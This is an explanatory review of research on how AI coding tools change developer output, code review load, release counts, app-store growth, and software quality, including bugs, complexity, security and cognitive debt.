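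In October, Amazon vice president Terk Terkowitz told engineers that counting tokens or lines of code was a "deeply flawed" way to judge productivity, and that anyone who found AI didn't help with their work should explain why to their manager. But Terkowitz also encouraged managers to look at the lightest and heaviest users on their teams, and to ask whether the heaviest were producing more. Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, had told staff that using AI was a "baseline expectation", but in September 2026 he complained about "slop grenades", AI-written emails and code that leave colleagues with more to check.

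Pressure to produce can also stop people from learning to use AI well. Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, call this the "Productivity Pressure Paradox". Developers need time to find out what a tool is good for, and their output may drop while they do. If managers expect more output from the start, developers are likely to fall back on methods they already know.

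Colleagues may do more than orders to persuade engineers to use AI. Microsoft offered its engineers two agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, which they control by typing commands in a text window. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied who tried Copilot CLI in early 2026. When more than a quarter of the people under the same second-level manager had recently used it, an engineer's odds of trying it were about three times as high as when nobody had. But similar people often work together, and some managers may have told their teams to use it, so the researchers can't be sure that engineers were copying each other.

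### Who checks all the new code?

At the company with the doubling target, total pull requests rose 3.1-fold from early 2025 to April 2026, because more developers were active and each produced more. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

The company responded mainly by automating code review. The share of pull requests that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%.

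People still reviewed more pull requests than before because the total grew so quickly. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the shares apply to those dates, the number with a human review rose from 89 to about 211, and the number without one rose roughly ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, down from 39% to 21%. About half received only a silent approval, which is an approval with no written comment. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but gave twice as many silent approvals as before. The records don't show whether a silent approval followed careful reading or a quick glance.

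Pull requests written with AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author. They drew about 9% more human comments but didn't go through more rounds of correction. According to He and colleagues, the most likely explanation is that reviewers were overloaded, which would also limit how much of the extra code becomes finished software.

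Across the whole company, the time within which 90% of merged pull requests were finished peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. It fell only because the company had begun letting AI approve some changes, so fewer of them had to wait for a person. For pull requests that received written comments from a person, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

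Code quality didn't visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures are crude, because someone has to notice a problem before reverting a change, and code can be hard to maintain for years without anyone undoing it. Automating reviews may still cause the company problems later, even if it caused none in the first ten months.

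### How typical is this company?

The company's managers were enthusiastic about AI, its developers had no spending limit on AI tools, and much of its code was new. Because these conditions were so favourable, He and colleagues regard their estimates as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. The case shows that a company can double its pull requests without obvious cheating, and what happened to this company's reviewers when it did. But one case isn't enough to predict results at other companies, and because nobody assigned AI at random, we can't know how much of the increase AI caused.

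*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) covers a far larger company, Microsoft, where it tracked 16,223 engineers over 43 weeks of 2025. Copilot was already so common there that a trial would have meant taking it away from people, so the study compared weeks in which an engineer used Copilot heavily, moderately or lightly with weeks in which the same engineer didn't use it at all. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in weeks of heavy use, 39% more in weeks of moderate use and 21% more in weeks of light use.

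People may use Copilot more in weeks when they work more, so the researchers compared weeks in which people spent similar amounts of time in code editors and web browsers. This comparison probably misses part of the benefit, since Copilot may also reduce the time people spend coding. If a team deadline were behind the increase, teammates' output should have risen about as much, but it rose by only 1% or 2%. Using Copilot in programs such as Word and Outlook didn't predict more pull requests, so general enthusiasm for AI wasn't the reason either. The increase was largest, at 70%, for pull requests that changed seven or more files, so developers probably weren't just splitting their work into smaller pull requests.

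The type of work is harder to rule out. An engineer might spend one week building simple features and the next looking for the cause of a rare crash. They would probably use Copilot more and open more pull requests in the first week, even if Copilot contributed little. The 40.5% is therefore a poor guide to how much Copilot would raise an engineer's output over a year. The randomised trials by Cui and colleagues, which found a 26% increase with autocomplete, are a better guide, though they tested an older version of the tool.

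In their study of the newer agents, Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated a gain of 24% (interval about 15% to 34%). They used the output of engineers who had never used either agent to predict what early adopters would have merged without one. The gain came on top of any benefit from Copilot in the editor and lasted through the nearly four months of the study. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the agents had arrived in October 2025, they found no gain, which suggests that adopters weren't already pulling ahead of other engineers. But the adopters had chosen to use the agents, and the researchers acknowledge that they work for a company that sells such tools.

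NAV IT, the technology division of Norway's welfare administration, saw no clear gain after giving Copilot to 100 volunteers in September 2023. *Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot* (Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues, 2025) analysed two years of commits by 25 users and 14 non-users. The users committed more than twice as often as the non-users after Copilot arrived, but they had also done so before, so the later gap is not evidence that Copilot increased their output.

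After adopting Copilot, the users added about 200 lines a week, up from 188, and their commits didn't change significantly. None of them reported becoming less productive, and many felt slightly more productive, but these impressions weren't clearly related to changes in how much they committed. Several said in interviews that Copilot spared them tedious work, a benefit that might not show up in their commits.

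The Norwegian result is compatible with the others. Even with thousands of developers, Cui and colleagues could measure the effect of autocomplete only roughly, so a study with 25 users could easily have missed a gain of 20% or 30%. The Norwegian study also ended before agents became common, so it provides little evidence about what they would do for a public agency today.

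## Why does much more code yield only a little more software?

AI tools speed up writing code far more than turning it into a finished program. People still do much of the reviewing, combining and releasing, so extra code has to wait for them. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer and colleagues, May 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and estimated that three generations of AI tools together raised commits by 180%, the number of projects people worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

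### Comparing adopters with developers a year earlier

The researchers first had to find out when each developer started using AI. They used Microsoft's internal records for some tools and public traces for others. Claude Code, for example, reads instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, so they took the date a developer first edited such a file as the date of adoption.

They paired each adopter with a developer who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier, had made a similar number of commits over the previous 11 weeks, and had never visibly adopted any of the tools. For tools with only subscription records, they matched on the same week one year earlier instead of the exact date. For example, a developer who started using Claude Code on 10 June 2025 might be paired with one who opened a pull request on 10 June 2024.

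Comparing adopters in late 2025 with partners from late 2024 avoids two problems. By 2025, many apparent non-adopters were probably using AI privately, which would have made the tools look less useful. Developers who avoided AI in 2025 may have been less active for other reasons, which would have made the tools look more useful. The drawback is that anything else that raised adopters' activity in late 2025, but not their partners' a year earlier, counts as an effect of AI.

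Several checks support the comparison. Before adoption, the two groups' output followed the same trend. The estimated 36% rise in commits from autocomplete is in the same range as the 26% rise in pull requests in the randomised trials by Cui and colleagues. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025, which a burst of enthusiasm at adoption wouldn't explain.

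Demirer and colleagues checked their results against two tools without AI, GitHub Pro, which is a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Developers who adopted either tool became much busier at first, but most of the increase faded within about five weeks. The researchers therefore rely on results from 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. By then, Docker users were making 23% more commits, and users of interactive agents were making 109% more.

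The check is less reassuring for releases, which rose by 12% among Docker adopters, compared with 20% among adopters of interactive agents and 10% among adopters of autocomplete. The 12% may not be an error in the method, because Docker may really help people release software. But if it were an error, only about 8 percentage points of the interactive agents' gain would remain, which is small enough to be due to chance.

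### From lines of code to releases

The table shows how much each tool raised output at each stage. The last column adds the three effects together, as the study does to get its rounded totals of 180%, 50% and 30%.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
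| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | No estimate | 30% |

The study didn't follow any developer through all three generations of tools. The autocomplete users started in 2022 and the agent users in 2025, so the totals are a rough guide to what one developer might gain from using all the tools. There is no release figure for autonomous agents because they can't publish releases themselves. If they helped their users release more, most of that gain should appear in the figure for interactive agents, since few developers used only autonomous agents.

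These percentages are also averages across people, so occasional programmers count as much as busy ones. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but the two together produce only 11% more. Busy developers did gain least. Interactive agents raised commits by only 12% among the tenth of developers who had made the most commits, and had no measurable effect on releases among the tenth who had released most often. Total output therefore probably rose by less than the percentages in the table.

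AI's wordy code could explain part of the fall from lines to commits, but not the fall from pull requests to releases. Developers might instead be splitting their work into smaller pieces, which would inflate the counts in the middle of the table. Demirer and colleagues found that lines per commit didn't fall after adoption, although wordier code could have offset the effect of some splitting.

Releases are an imperfect measure of finished software too. Each week, the researchers counted how many of a developer's recent projects published a release. A release with ten new features counts the same as one with two, and a team that publishes every month however much it has built will show no gain, so the 20% may be too low. On the other hand, someone who works on more projects will tend to score higher even if each project publishes releases no more often than before.

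### How human effort limits the gain

The study explains the shrinking gains with what economists call weak links. When a process needs all its steps, the ones that don't improve limit the result. In the model, each stage of software production combines the previous stage's output with new effort. For example, an engineer with twice as many commits to combine into a pull request still has to check that they work together.

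How much the extra code helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, extra code is useless without extra human effort, like extra buses without drivers. At high values, plenty of code can make up for a shortage of review. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is close enough to zero that extra code adds little without more human effort.

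If AI multiplies the output of one stage and people's effort at the next stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

A is the factor by which AI multiplies the first stage's output, so A = 3 means three times as much code. θ (theta) measures how heavily the next stage depends on that output. If θ is 0.5, 1% more code raises the next stage's output by about 0.5%. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, and ρ (rho) equals (σ − 1)/σ, so when σ is 0.25, ρ is −3.

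For example, if θ = 0.5 and AI triples the amount of code, the next stage produces only 24% more. Three to the power of −3 is about 0.037. Halving that and adding 0.5 gives about 0.519, which raised to the power of −1/3 is 1.24. With unlimited code, the first term shrinks to zero, leaving 0.5 to the power of −1/3, which is 1.26. Tripling the code therefore gives nearly all the gain that any amount of code could bring.

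If the next stage depends more on code and less on people, extra code raises its output more. With θ = 0.9, tripling the code multiplies that output by 1.96, and unlimited code multiplies it by 2.15.

Demirer and colleagues chose θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 because these values best fit the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. Starting from autocomplete's 228% rise in lines of code, the formula predicts gains of 54%, 30%, 19%, 13% and 9% at the five later stages. The measured gains were 51%, 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%. Even unlimited code would raise the predicted gain in releases only from 9.1% to 9.5%.

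Interactive agents raised releases by about 20%, twice the maximum increase the model predicts from unlimited code. This is probably because they also help with later stages, for example by editing several files together or summarising changes for a reviewer. When the researchers treated these agents as tools that only write code, the model underestimated their effect on files, commits and pull requests by about two thirds.

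The maximum gain depends heavily on σ. With θ = 0.5, unlimited code could raise the next stage's output 1.26-fold if σ is 0.25, twofold if it is 0.5 and eightfold if it is 0.75. If σ is 1 or more, the gain has no limit. The estimate of 0.25 depends largely on the steep fall from lines of code to files, and lines are the least reliable measure in the study. Adopters of GitHub Pro and Docker also changed about 180% more lines, without AI. If much of autocomplete's 228% increase has the same cause, the real fall is less steep and σ is probably higher. The researchers call the model highly stylised and its results suggestive, so 0.25 shouldn't be treated as a measured property of software work.

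### What changes if AI reviews the code too?

The limits above assume that people put the same effort into the later stages as before. But developers who spend less time typing can spend more time reviewing, and AI can do some of the reviewing. If the effective effort at the next stage rises by a factor of B, the second term in the brackets changes from (1 − θ) to (1 − θ)B^ρ. The table applies this to a single stage, with σ still at 0.25.

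| What AI changes | Next stage's output if θ = 0.5 | If θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as much code, same review capacity | 1.24 times | 1.96 times |
| Unlimited code, same review capacity | 1.26 times | 2.15 times |
| Three times as much code, twice the review capacity | 2.31 times | 2.79 times |
| Three times as much code and review capacity | 3 times | 3 times |

Once code is plentiful, doubling review capacity raises releases more than any further increase in code. Likewise, a tool that modestly improves a late stage can raise releases more than one that greatly speeds up typing, because its benefit passes through fewer stages. If AI removed the need for human effort at every stage, output would have no limit in the model. But if AI did everything except decide what to release, people's capacity to make that decision would limit output.

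*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that companies should already make this change, because agents can now do everything that code review is for, including catching defects and spreading knowledge within a team. It also argues that requiring people to approve AI-written code creates a new bottleneck and gives only the appearance of safety. Some projects are moving in this direction. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) studied pull requests from five autonomous agents and found that automated reviews outnumbered human ones for some of the agents, though pull requests from Copilot's agent still needed several human reviews each.

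The company in the previous section that doubled its pull requests also relied on AI reviewers to keep up. In the model, an AI review raises B only to the extent that it does the work of a human review. If an AI reviewer approves code with a serious fault, whoever repairs the program later has to do that work instead.

Companies can also ease the bottleneck by moving people. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports Demirer's advice to make coding teams smaller and put more resources into merging, releasing and maintaining software. Demirer expects AI to help with bottlenecks that don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge, such as the paperwork around approvals. An agent would have more trouble with decisions that do depend on it, such as whether a clinic's patients will put up with two text messages instead of one.

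### More apps, but little sign of more users

If AI makes software cheaper to produce, many more new programs should appear in app stores. Demirer and colleagues tracked new releases in four marketplaces: Apple's App Store, Google Play for Android phones, the Chrome Web Store for browser extensions, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs. They excluded apps by Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, which often come preinstalled.

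For three of the four, they also added up how much people used each month's new apps in the apps' first three months. Apple doesn't publish downloads, so they counted ratings for the App Store. The last column of the table shows the share of new apps with almost no audience, defined as fewer than ten ratings on the App Store, about 100 downloads or fewer on Google Play, or fewer than ten downloads on Chrome.

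| Marketplace | New apps per month | Total early use of new apps | Share with almost no audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| App Store | From 30,000–50,000 in 2023 to early 2025, to about 100,000 in April 2026 | Roughly flat | From 79% to 86% |
| Google Play | From 42,000 in January 2025 to about 60,000 in mid-2026 | Roughly flat | Rose slightly |
| Chrome Web Store | From about 5,000 in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026 | Falling, as before 2025 | From 18% to 31% |
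| SourceForge | No acceleration | Not shown | Not shown |

Other counts confirm the surge at Apple. According to the research firm Sensor Tower, the number of new apps rose by 30% in 2025 to nearly 600,000, after falling by 48% between 2016 and 2024. Tilley's *The Vibe Coding Effect?* reports that it rose by 84% from a year earlier in the first quarter of 2026, to 235,800. Vibe coding means describing what you want and letting AI write the program.

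AI may not have caused the whole increase. Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) credits AI tools but also TikTok and Instagram, which had begun to bring unknown apps millions of downloads. On Chrome, growth had already started in 2024, before agents were available. Google Play's numbers had been falling for years. They are harder to interpret because Google removes far more apps than the other stores do.

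Two things could explain why total early use stayed flat. One is that the extra apps aren't good enough. AI helps people build an app that a store will accept, but they still have to test it, polish it and find out what users want. Easier coding may also attract people who never planned to do that work.

The other explanation is that people's time and attention are limited. Someone who plays a puzzle game on the bus each morning has no more time to play when the store offers twice as many puzzle games. A good new app may also go unnoticed among so many others. Demirer and colleagues can't tell the two explanations apart with their data. The difference matters because better AI could improve the apps but wouldn't give people more time to use them.

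The study also concludes that the new apps aren't helping consumers find programs that suit them better, which seems too strong. Its reason is that a growing share of the apps attract almost nobody. On the App Store, the share of new apps with at least ten ratings did fall, from 21% to 14%. But if those shares apply to Sensor Tower's 84% increase in new apps, then for every 100 new apps a year earlier there were now 184, and the number with at least ten ratings rose from 21 to about 26. More apps may therefore be finding a small audience, even though most of the extra ones aren't.

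Three months is also a short time for an app to become popular, and the data include barely a year of apps made with agents. Ratings and downloads don't measure how much an app matters to its users. An app that helps 200 people manage a rare disease could matter more to them than a popular game does to its players.

### Does the same thing happen inside companies?

The GitHub results cover only public projects, and most companies keep their code private. Using GitHub's internal records for November 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that their public data identified only 24% of the people who used autonomous agents. But 73% of the identified users' agent activity was public, so the study probably gives a fair picture of the developers it includes. App stores also leave out the software that companies build for internal use or sell directly to other businesses, which is a large part of the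 industry. The study measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

Chen and Stratton fill some of this gap with data from Jellyfish, a company whose product tracks engineering teams' work. They compared firms that adopted AI early with firms that adopted it later or not at all. In the August 2026 version of their paper, which covers 718 firms up to March 2026, agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These gains are smaller than the ones on GitHub, partly because they are averages for whole firms, including engineers who rarely used the tools.

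The researchers measured finished work by counting completed issues on teams' task lists and completed epics, which are groups of issues that make up a whole feature or project. An issue counted as complete only once its code was in use. Both measures rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but chance could explain the increases, and the data rule out a rise in output of more than 12%.

Counting completed issues avoids one weakness of counting releases, because a release with twice as many completed issues counts twice as much. But firms might have started writing bigger issues once they had AI. Chen and Stratton checked for this with a model that predicts how long an engineer would need to complete each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time.

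The paper's 14 November 2026 revision adds data up to August and reduces the number of firms to 655, according to Woodruff (2026) in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. The estimates may therefore have changed, particularly because the new version covers five more months in which firms used agents.

The company records also show that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for correction. Reviewers therefore had more changes to check, and each one needed more of their attention. Something similar may happen in open-source projects, where Song and colleagues found that an AI assistant brought in more contributions but also more coordination, according to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026). The formula's limits assume that each change takes people as much effort as it did before AI. If it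 now takes more, the real gain will be smaller still.

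## Is software written with AI worse?

After firms adopt AI agents, reviewers send back more changes for correction, but this happens before release, so the finished software isn't necessarily worse. The studies with the best comparison groups found no clear increase in bugs and only a small increase in complexity for code of a given size. Companies that sell tools for measuring or checking code report much bigger problems, partly because of how they calculate them. But AI helps people produce far more code, so the total number of faults can rise even if each change is as good as before.

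Quality covers at least four things, and a program can do well on one and badly on another. In the clinic's booking system, a reminder that goes out at three in the morning is a defect. If a patient can open someone else's appointments by changing a number in the web address, that is a security flaw, even though everything seems to work. If adding email reminders means editing 30 files, the code is hard to change. And if nobody at the supplier knows why the program never sends reminders on Sundays, the supplier no longer understands the system, even if the code is tidy.

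### Does AI-written code have more bugs?

Some of the best evidence on defects comes from Chen and Stratton's comparison of firms with and without agents. According to Woodruff, the study's November revision found no significant change in bug reports per developer after firms adopted agents (the estimate was slightly below zero). Pull requests rose by 36%. If the number of developers stayed about the same, bug reports per pull request fell by roughly a quarter.

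This result seems to have required more work from reviewers. They asked for nearly twice as many corrections per pull request, although pull requests hadn't grown, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the paper's earlier version. In the revision, Chen and Stratton estimate that firms put 43% more labour into reviewing and 23% less into coding. The drafts were probably worse, and reviewers caught many of the extra faults. But some firms may have tightened their approval rules after outages, which would have led reviewers to send back more changes even if the drafts were just as good.

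Bug reports include only faults that somebody noticed and wrote down. The data also leave out incidents, which are failures, such as outages, that affect a running system. A single incident can cost more than dozens of ordinary bugs.

### Why do vendors report so many more failures?

Faros sells software that tracks engineering teams' work and their use of AI. In *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), the company analysed two years of records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, comparing each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Bugs per pull request were 29% higher in the high-use quarters, and incidents per pull request were 243% higher.

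The 243% rise in incidents per pull request doesn't fit Faros's other figures. Incidents per month rose by 58%, and each developer merged 16% more pull requests. If the teams stayed the same size, incidents per pull request should have risen by about 36%. For the 243% to be right, the number of pull requests would have had to fall by more than half. Faros may have calculated the figures from different sets of teams, or a few teams that went from almost no incidents to several may have raised the average. The same calculation for bugs gives an increase of 33%, close to the reported 29%.

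The method also has no comparison group. If a company gained customers over those two years, or started recording incidents more carefully, the extra incidents count as an effect of AI. And Faros published only measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so a measure of quality that stayed flat would not have appeared in the report.

Faros also reports an 861% rise in churn, which it defines as the number of lines deleted for each line added. A team that used to delete 10 lines for every 100 it added would now delete 96. Developers may be throwing away bad AI code soon after accepting it. But they may also be using AI to replace old code they never had time to deal with before, which would be an improvement. Faros acknowledges that it can't distinguish between these explanations with its data.

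A few months later, Faros published new figures, based on the most recent 12 months of records, in *The AI code quality mirage* (2026).

| Change with greater AI use | Data to March 2026 | Newer data |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per pull request | +243% | +15% |
| Incidents per month | +58% | +125% |
| Bugs per pull request | +29% | +44% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31% | +76% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51% | +72% |

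The newer incident figures are at least consistent with each other. A team that used to merge 100 pull requests a month and have two incidents would now merge about 197 and have 4.5. Nearly all of the extra incidents come from merging more changes, rather than from each change being riskier. Faros concludes that individual changes have become safer since the first months of heavy AI use. That may be true, but the first estimate was so doubtful that the fall from 243% to 15% is weak evidence for it.

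Other vendors report problems too. Cortex, which sells software for managing engineering work, surveyed about 50 engineering leaders and used data from several organisations. It found that incidents per pull request rose 23.5%. New Relic, which sells tools for monitoring live systems, surveyed 200 technology leaders. Of these, 78% said incidents had increased, yet 94% rated AI code better than human code at the time of review.

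In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani finds these results convincing because they come from organisations with no shared agenda, some of which compete with each other. But the vendors share an interest, since they all sell more if customers believe that AI-written code needs watching. Their estimates also agree only on the direction of the change, ranging from 15% to 243% for incidents per pull request.

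Chen and Stratton's data also came from companies that pay a vendor, in this case Jellyfish, to measure their engineers' work. The type of customer is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement about bugs. The comparison group is a more likely explanation, and it's a good reason to trust the academic result more. Only the vendors have evidence on incidents, though, and a moderate increase is plausible.

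### Does AI make code harder to change?

Hasty or messy code creates future work, which programmers call technical debt. Some of the researchers who studied the company with the doubling target had earlier looked for this debt in open-source projects that adopted Cursor. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) identified 806 such projects on GitHub from the configuration files that Cursor users can add to a project. It took the first change to such a file as the date of adoption, and used difference-in-differences to compare these projects with 1,380 similar ones that hadn't visibly adopted Cursor.

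In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have and made 55% more commits. Both gains disappeared after two months. The researchers measured quality with SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely problems without running it. After adoption, the number of warnings rose by 30%, and the complexity score, which measures how hard the code is for a person to follow, rose by 42%. Both increases persisted after the gains in output disappeared.

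Most of the increase came from the projects' growth, since larger programs tend to have more warnings and more complexity. After accounting for size, He and colleagues found no more warnings than they would expect without Cursor, but the code was still about 9% more complex, so it was only slightly worse line for line.

The researchers also found that projects tended to grow more slowly after their code became more complex or collected more warnings, which could explain some, but not all, of the lost speed. They estimate that complexity would have to increase roughly threefold, or warnings roughly fivefold, to cancel out Cursor's benefit. They suspect that many developers tried Cursor on tasks that suited it, became frustrated with harder ones, and stopped. A configuration file shows that someone in the project tried Cursor, but not that they kept using it. In projects where Cursor users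 had made at least 80% of the commits, the effects on quality were stronger, which makes a coincidence less likely.

Most of these projects were small, and half had three contributors or fewer. They adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. A company with mandatory review might have caught more of the problems. It's also unclear how much a complexity score designed for human-written code matters if an AI tool will make the next change.

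*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether code written with AI is harder to change, by asking people to change it. The study had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some of them first added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. New participants were then each randomly assigned one of the results to develop further without AI. If the assistants had produced messy code, the participants who received it should have taken longer than those who received code written without AI.

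The experiment found no significant difference in the time the second group took or in the quality of their final code, though it could have missed a small penalty from using AI. The lead researcher works at CodeScene, which sells a tool for measuring code quality, and the experiment used CodeScene's score. But the company would have had more to gain from finding a penalty.

The two studies' results conflict less than they appear to. Borg and colleagues tested a single feature, written in late 2024 with autocomplete and chat tools, while the Cursor study followed whole projects as months of changes accumulated. A 9% difference in complexity might well have no noticeable effect on one task. Participants in the experiment also had no chance to let the program grow far larger than it needed to be, a risk the researchers mention but didn't test.

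### Security flaws

Security is harder to judge than ordinary defects, because a program with a serious flaw can work perfectly until somebody attacks it. The warnings in the Cursor study included security problems, but the researchers counted them together with reliability and maintainability problems, so the 30% rise doesn't show whether the projects became less secure. Scanners also raise false alarms, and they can easily miss flaws that depend on what the program is for, such as letting a patient see everyone's appointments, which only a receptionist should be able to do.

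Several studies cited by He and colleagues found security flaws in code produced by earlier AI tools, namely autocomplete and chatbots. But people make such mistakes too, and controlled experiments have given conflicting results on whether developers write more or less secure code with AI's help. The researchers caution that these findings may not apply to agents, which can change dozens of files at once. A developer who approves 40 files from an agent may overlook a missing permission check that they might have spotted when accepting code one line at a time. But an agent can also run security tests that the developer would have skipped.

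Even if AI-written code has no more flaws per line than human-written code, a company that uses AI to produce twice as much code will have about twice as many flaws for attackers to find.

### How often do reviewers reject AI's work?

In a study by Watanabe and colleagues, cited in the Cursor paper, maintainers of open-source projects accepted 84% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code. Reviewing the wider research, He and colleagues report that agents' pull requests merge faster than people's but are accepted less often, and that developers later rewrite or delete more of the agents' code. Dev Interrupted's *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code* (2026) reports a much worse result from LinearB, another vendor of tools for tracking engineers' work, in whose data AI-assisted pull requests merged at less than half the rate of human ones.

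These rates depend heavily on who sends the code. Apache DataFusion, an open-source program for querying data, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts sending their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October, and one account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, explains that the project used to owe every contributor a careful review, because writing a pull request took real effort. When a short prompt can produce a pull request, reviewing it takes far longer than writing it. Such a project will reject a lot of AI-written code even if the tools are good, because people submit work they haven't checked or that nobody asked for.

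Lamb often sees code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or hides a symptom without fixing the cause. Code like this can pass every test and produce no warnings, so a reviewer has to know what the project needs in order to reject it.

Many reviews are too brief for that. *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) examined 77,949 merged pull requests and found that 62% of approvals came without a word. Within the same projects, that share had risen by 8.5 percentage points since 2022, after staying flat between 2019 and 2022. Reviewsaur, which published the report, sells a tool that quizzes reviewers on a change before they approve it. At the company with the doubling target, human review also became thinner, although the share of changes that developers later undid didn't rise.

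In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) found that after agents arrived in 103 projects, the 669 developers there reviewed code faster, in less detail and more permissively. So did 228 developers in projects without any visible agents, which makes it unclear whether agents caused the change. It may have some other cause, or AI may be affecting both groups in ways the records don't show. The developers who worked with agents also tested their code slightly more, and their pull request descriptions became 77% longer, so they don't seem to have become careless in general.

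### Cognitive debt

Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, has popularised the term "cognitive debt" for the gap between what a system does and what the people responsible for it understand. Technical debt, by contrast, is in the code. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Storey writes that even if the code is easy to understand, "the humans involved may have simply lost the plot". They may not know what the program is supposed to do, how it does it, or how to change it safely.

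Suppose an engineer tells an agent that the phone company charges triple on Sundays, so the agent adds one clear line that stops the clinic's booking system from sending reminders that day. Nobody records the reason. Two years later a colleague thinks the line is a mistake and deletes it. No test fails, but the clinic's phone bill goes up. Storey (2026) warns that cognitive debt tends to build up this way, without failed tests or obvious bugs to reveal it.

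Most of the evidence for the idea comes from experience. Storey watched it happen in an entrepreneurship course where student teams rushed to add features, and *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026) reproduces part of that account. Practitioners who read Storey's posts said they had the same problem. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. LeadDev ran the survey, and CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, paid for it. The answers show the worry is common, but they don't measure how much understanding teams have lost.

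Teams forgot how their systems worked long before AI, usually because people left. Those systems were at least written by people who understood the code at the time, whereas a developer who approves an agent's work may never have understood it. Approving unfamiliar code wasn't yet the norm at the firms in Chen and Stratton's data, where people who already knew the code did 83% of the reviews. But those firms rely heavily on such reviewers, and if fewer engineers come to know each part of a system, fewer can review changes to it.

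Writing down the reasons for each decision would help, and the longer descriptions that Awan found might record some of them. Those descriptions are less useful if an agent wrote them and nobody read them. In a follow-up post, Storey (2026) suggests that AI could also reduce cognitive debt if teams deliberately use it to make their thinking more visible. Whether individual programmers learn less when they use AI is a separate question, because a team can lose track of how its system works even if every member is highly skilled.

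### Will better models and automated review solve the problem?

Better models should reduce ordinary defects, and may already have done so. The Cursor study and the maintainability experiment both tested tools far behind those of late 2026, so their results could make today's code look worse than it is. The vendor data don't settle this, because the increase in incidents per pull request was smaller in Faros's second report than in its first, while the increase in bugs per pull request was larger.

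Automated reviewers can also find faults that people miss. Faros ran an AI review on 28 pull requests that its own engineers had approved and merged, and reports that every one had critical problems. AI companies are now building review into their coding tools. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic released a test version of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests on GitHub, in November 2026.

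So far, these tools don't seem to have given human reviewers more time. Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 people and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. Developers said AI made their reviews faster and better, but those who used it found it no easier to keep up with pull requests than those who didn't. Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the study, attributes this to the growing number of pull requests and to developers submitting code they haven't read. The survey can't show what would have happened without the tools. People with the longest queues may have been the most likely to adopt them.

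Automated review is also not always independent. In the survey Kerner describes, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on agents to review code that the same agents wrote. An agent that misread the request while writing the code may misread it again while checking it. A different model might avoid that mistake, but it would still need a written description of what the clinic wanted, and often there isn't one.

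The best argument for optimism is that people may not need to understand the code for much longer. If an agent can explain any part of a program on request, change it safely and repair it when it fails, complexity and cognitive debt would matter much less. Models have improved quickly enough that this can't be ruled out. But as of December 2026, Lamb knew of no valuable system in live use that agents had built, reviewed and maintained without substantial human review. People will still have to decide what a program should do, which is hard if they don't know what it does now.

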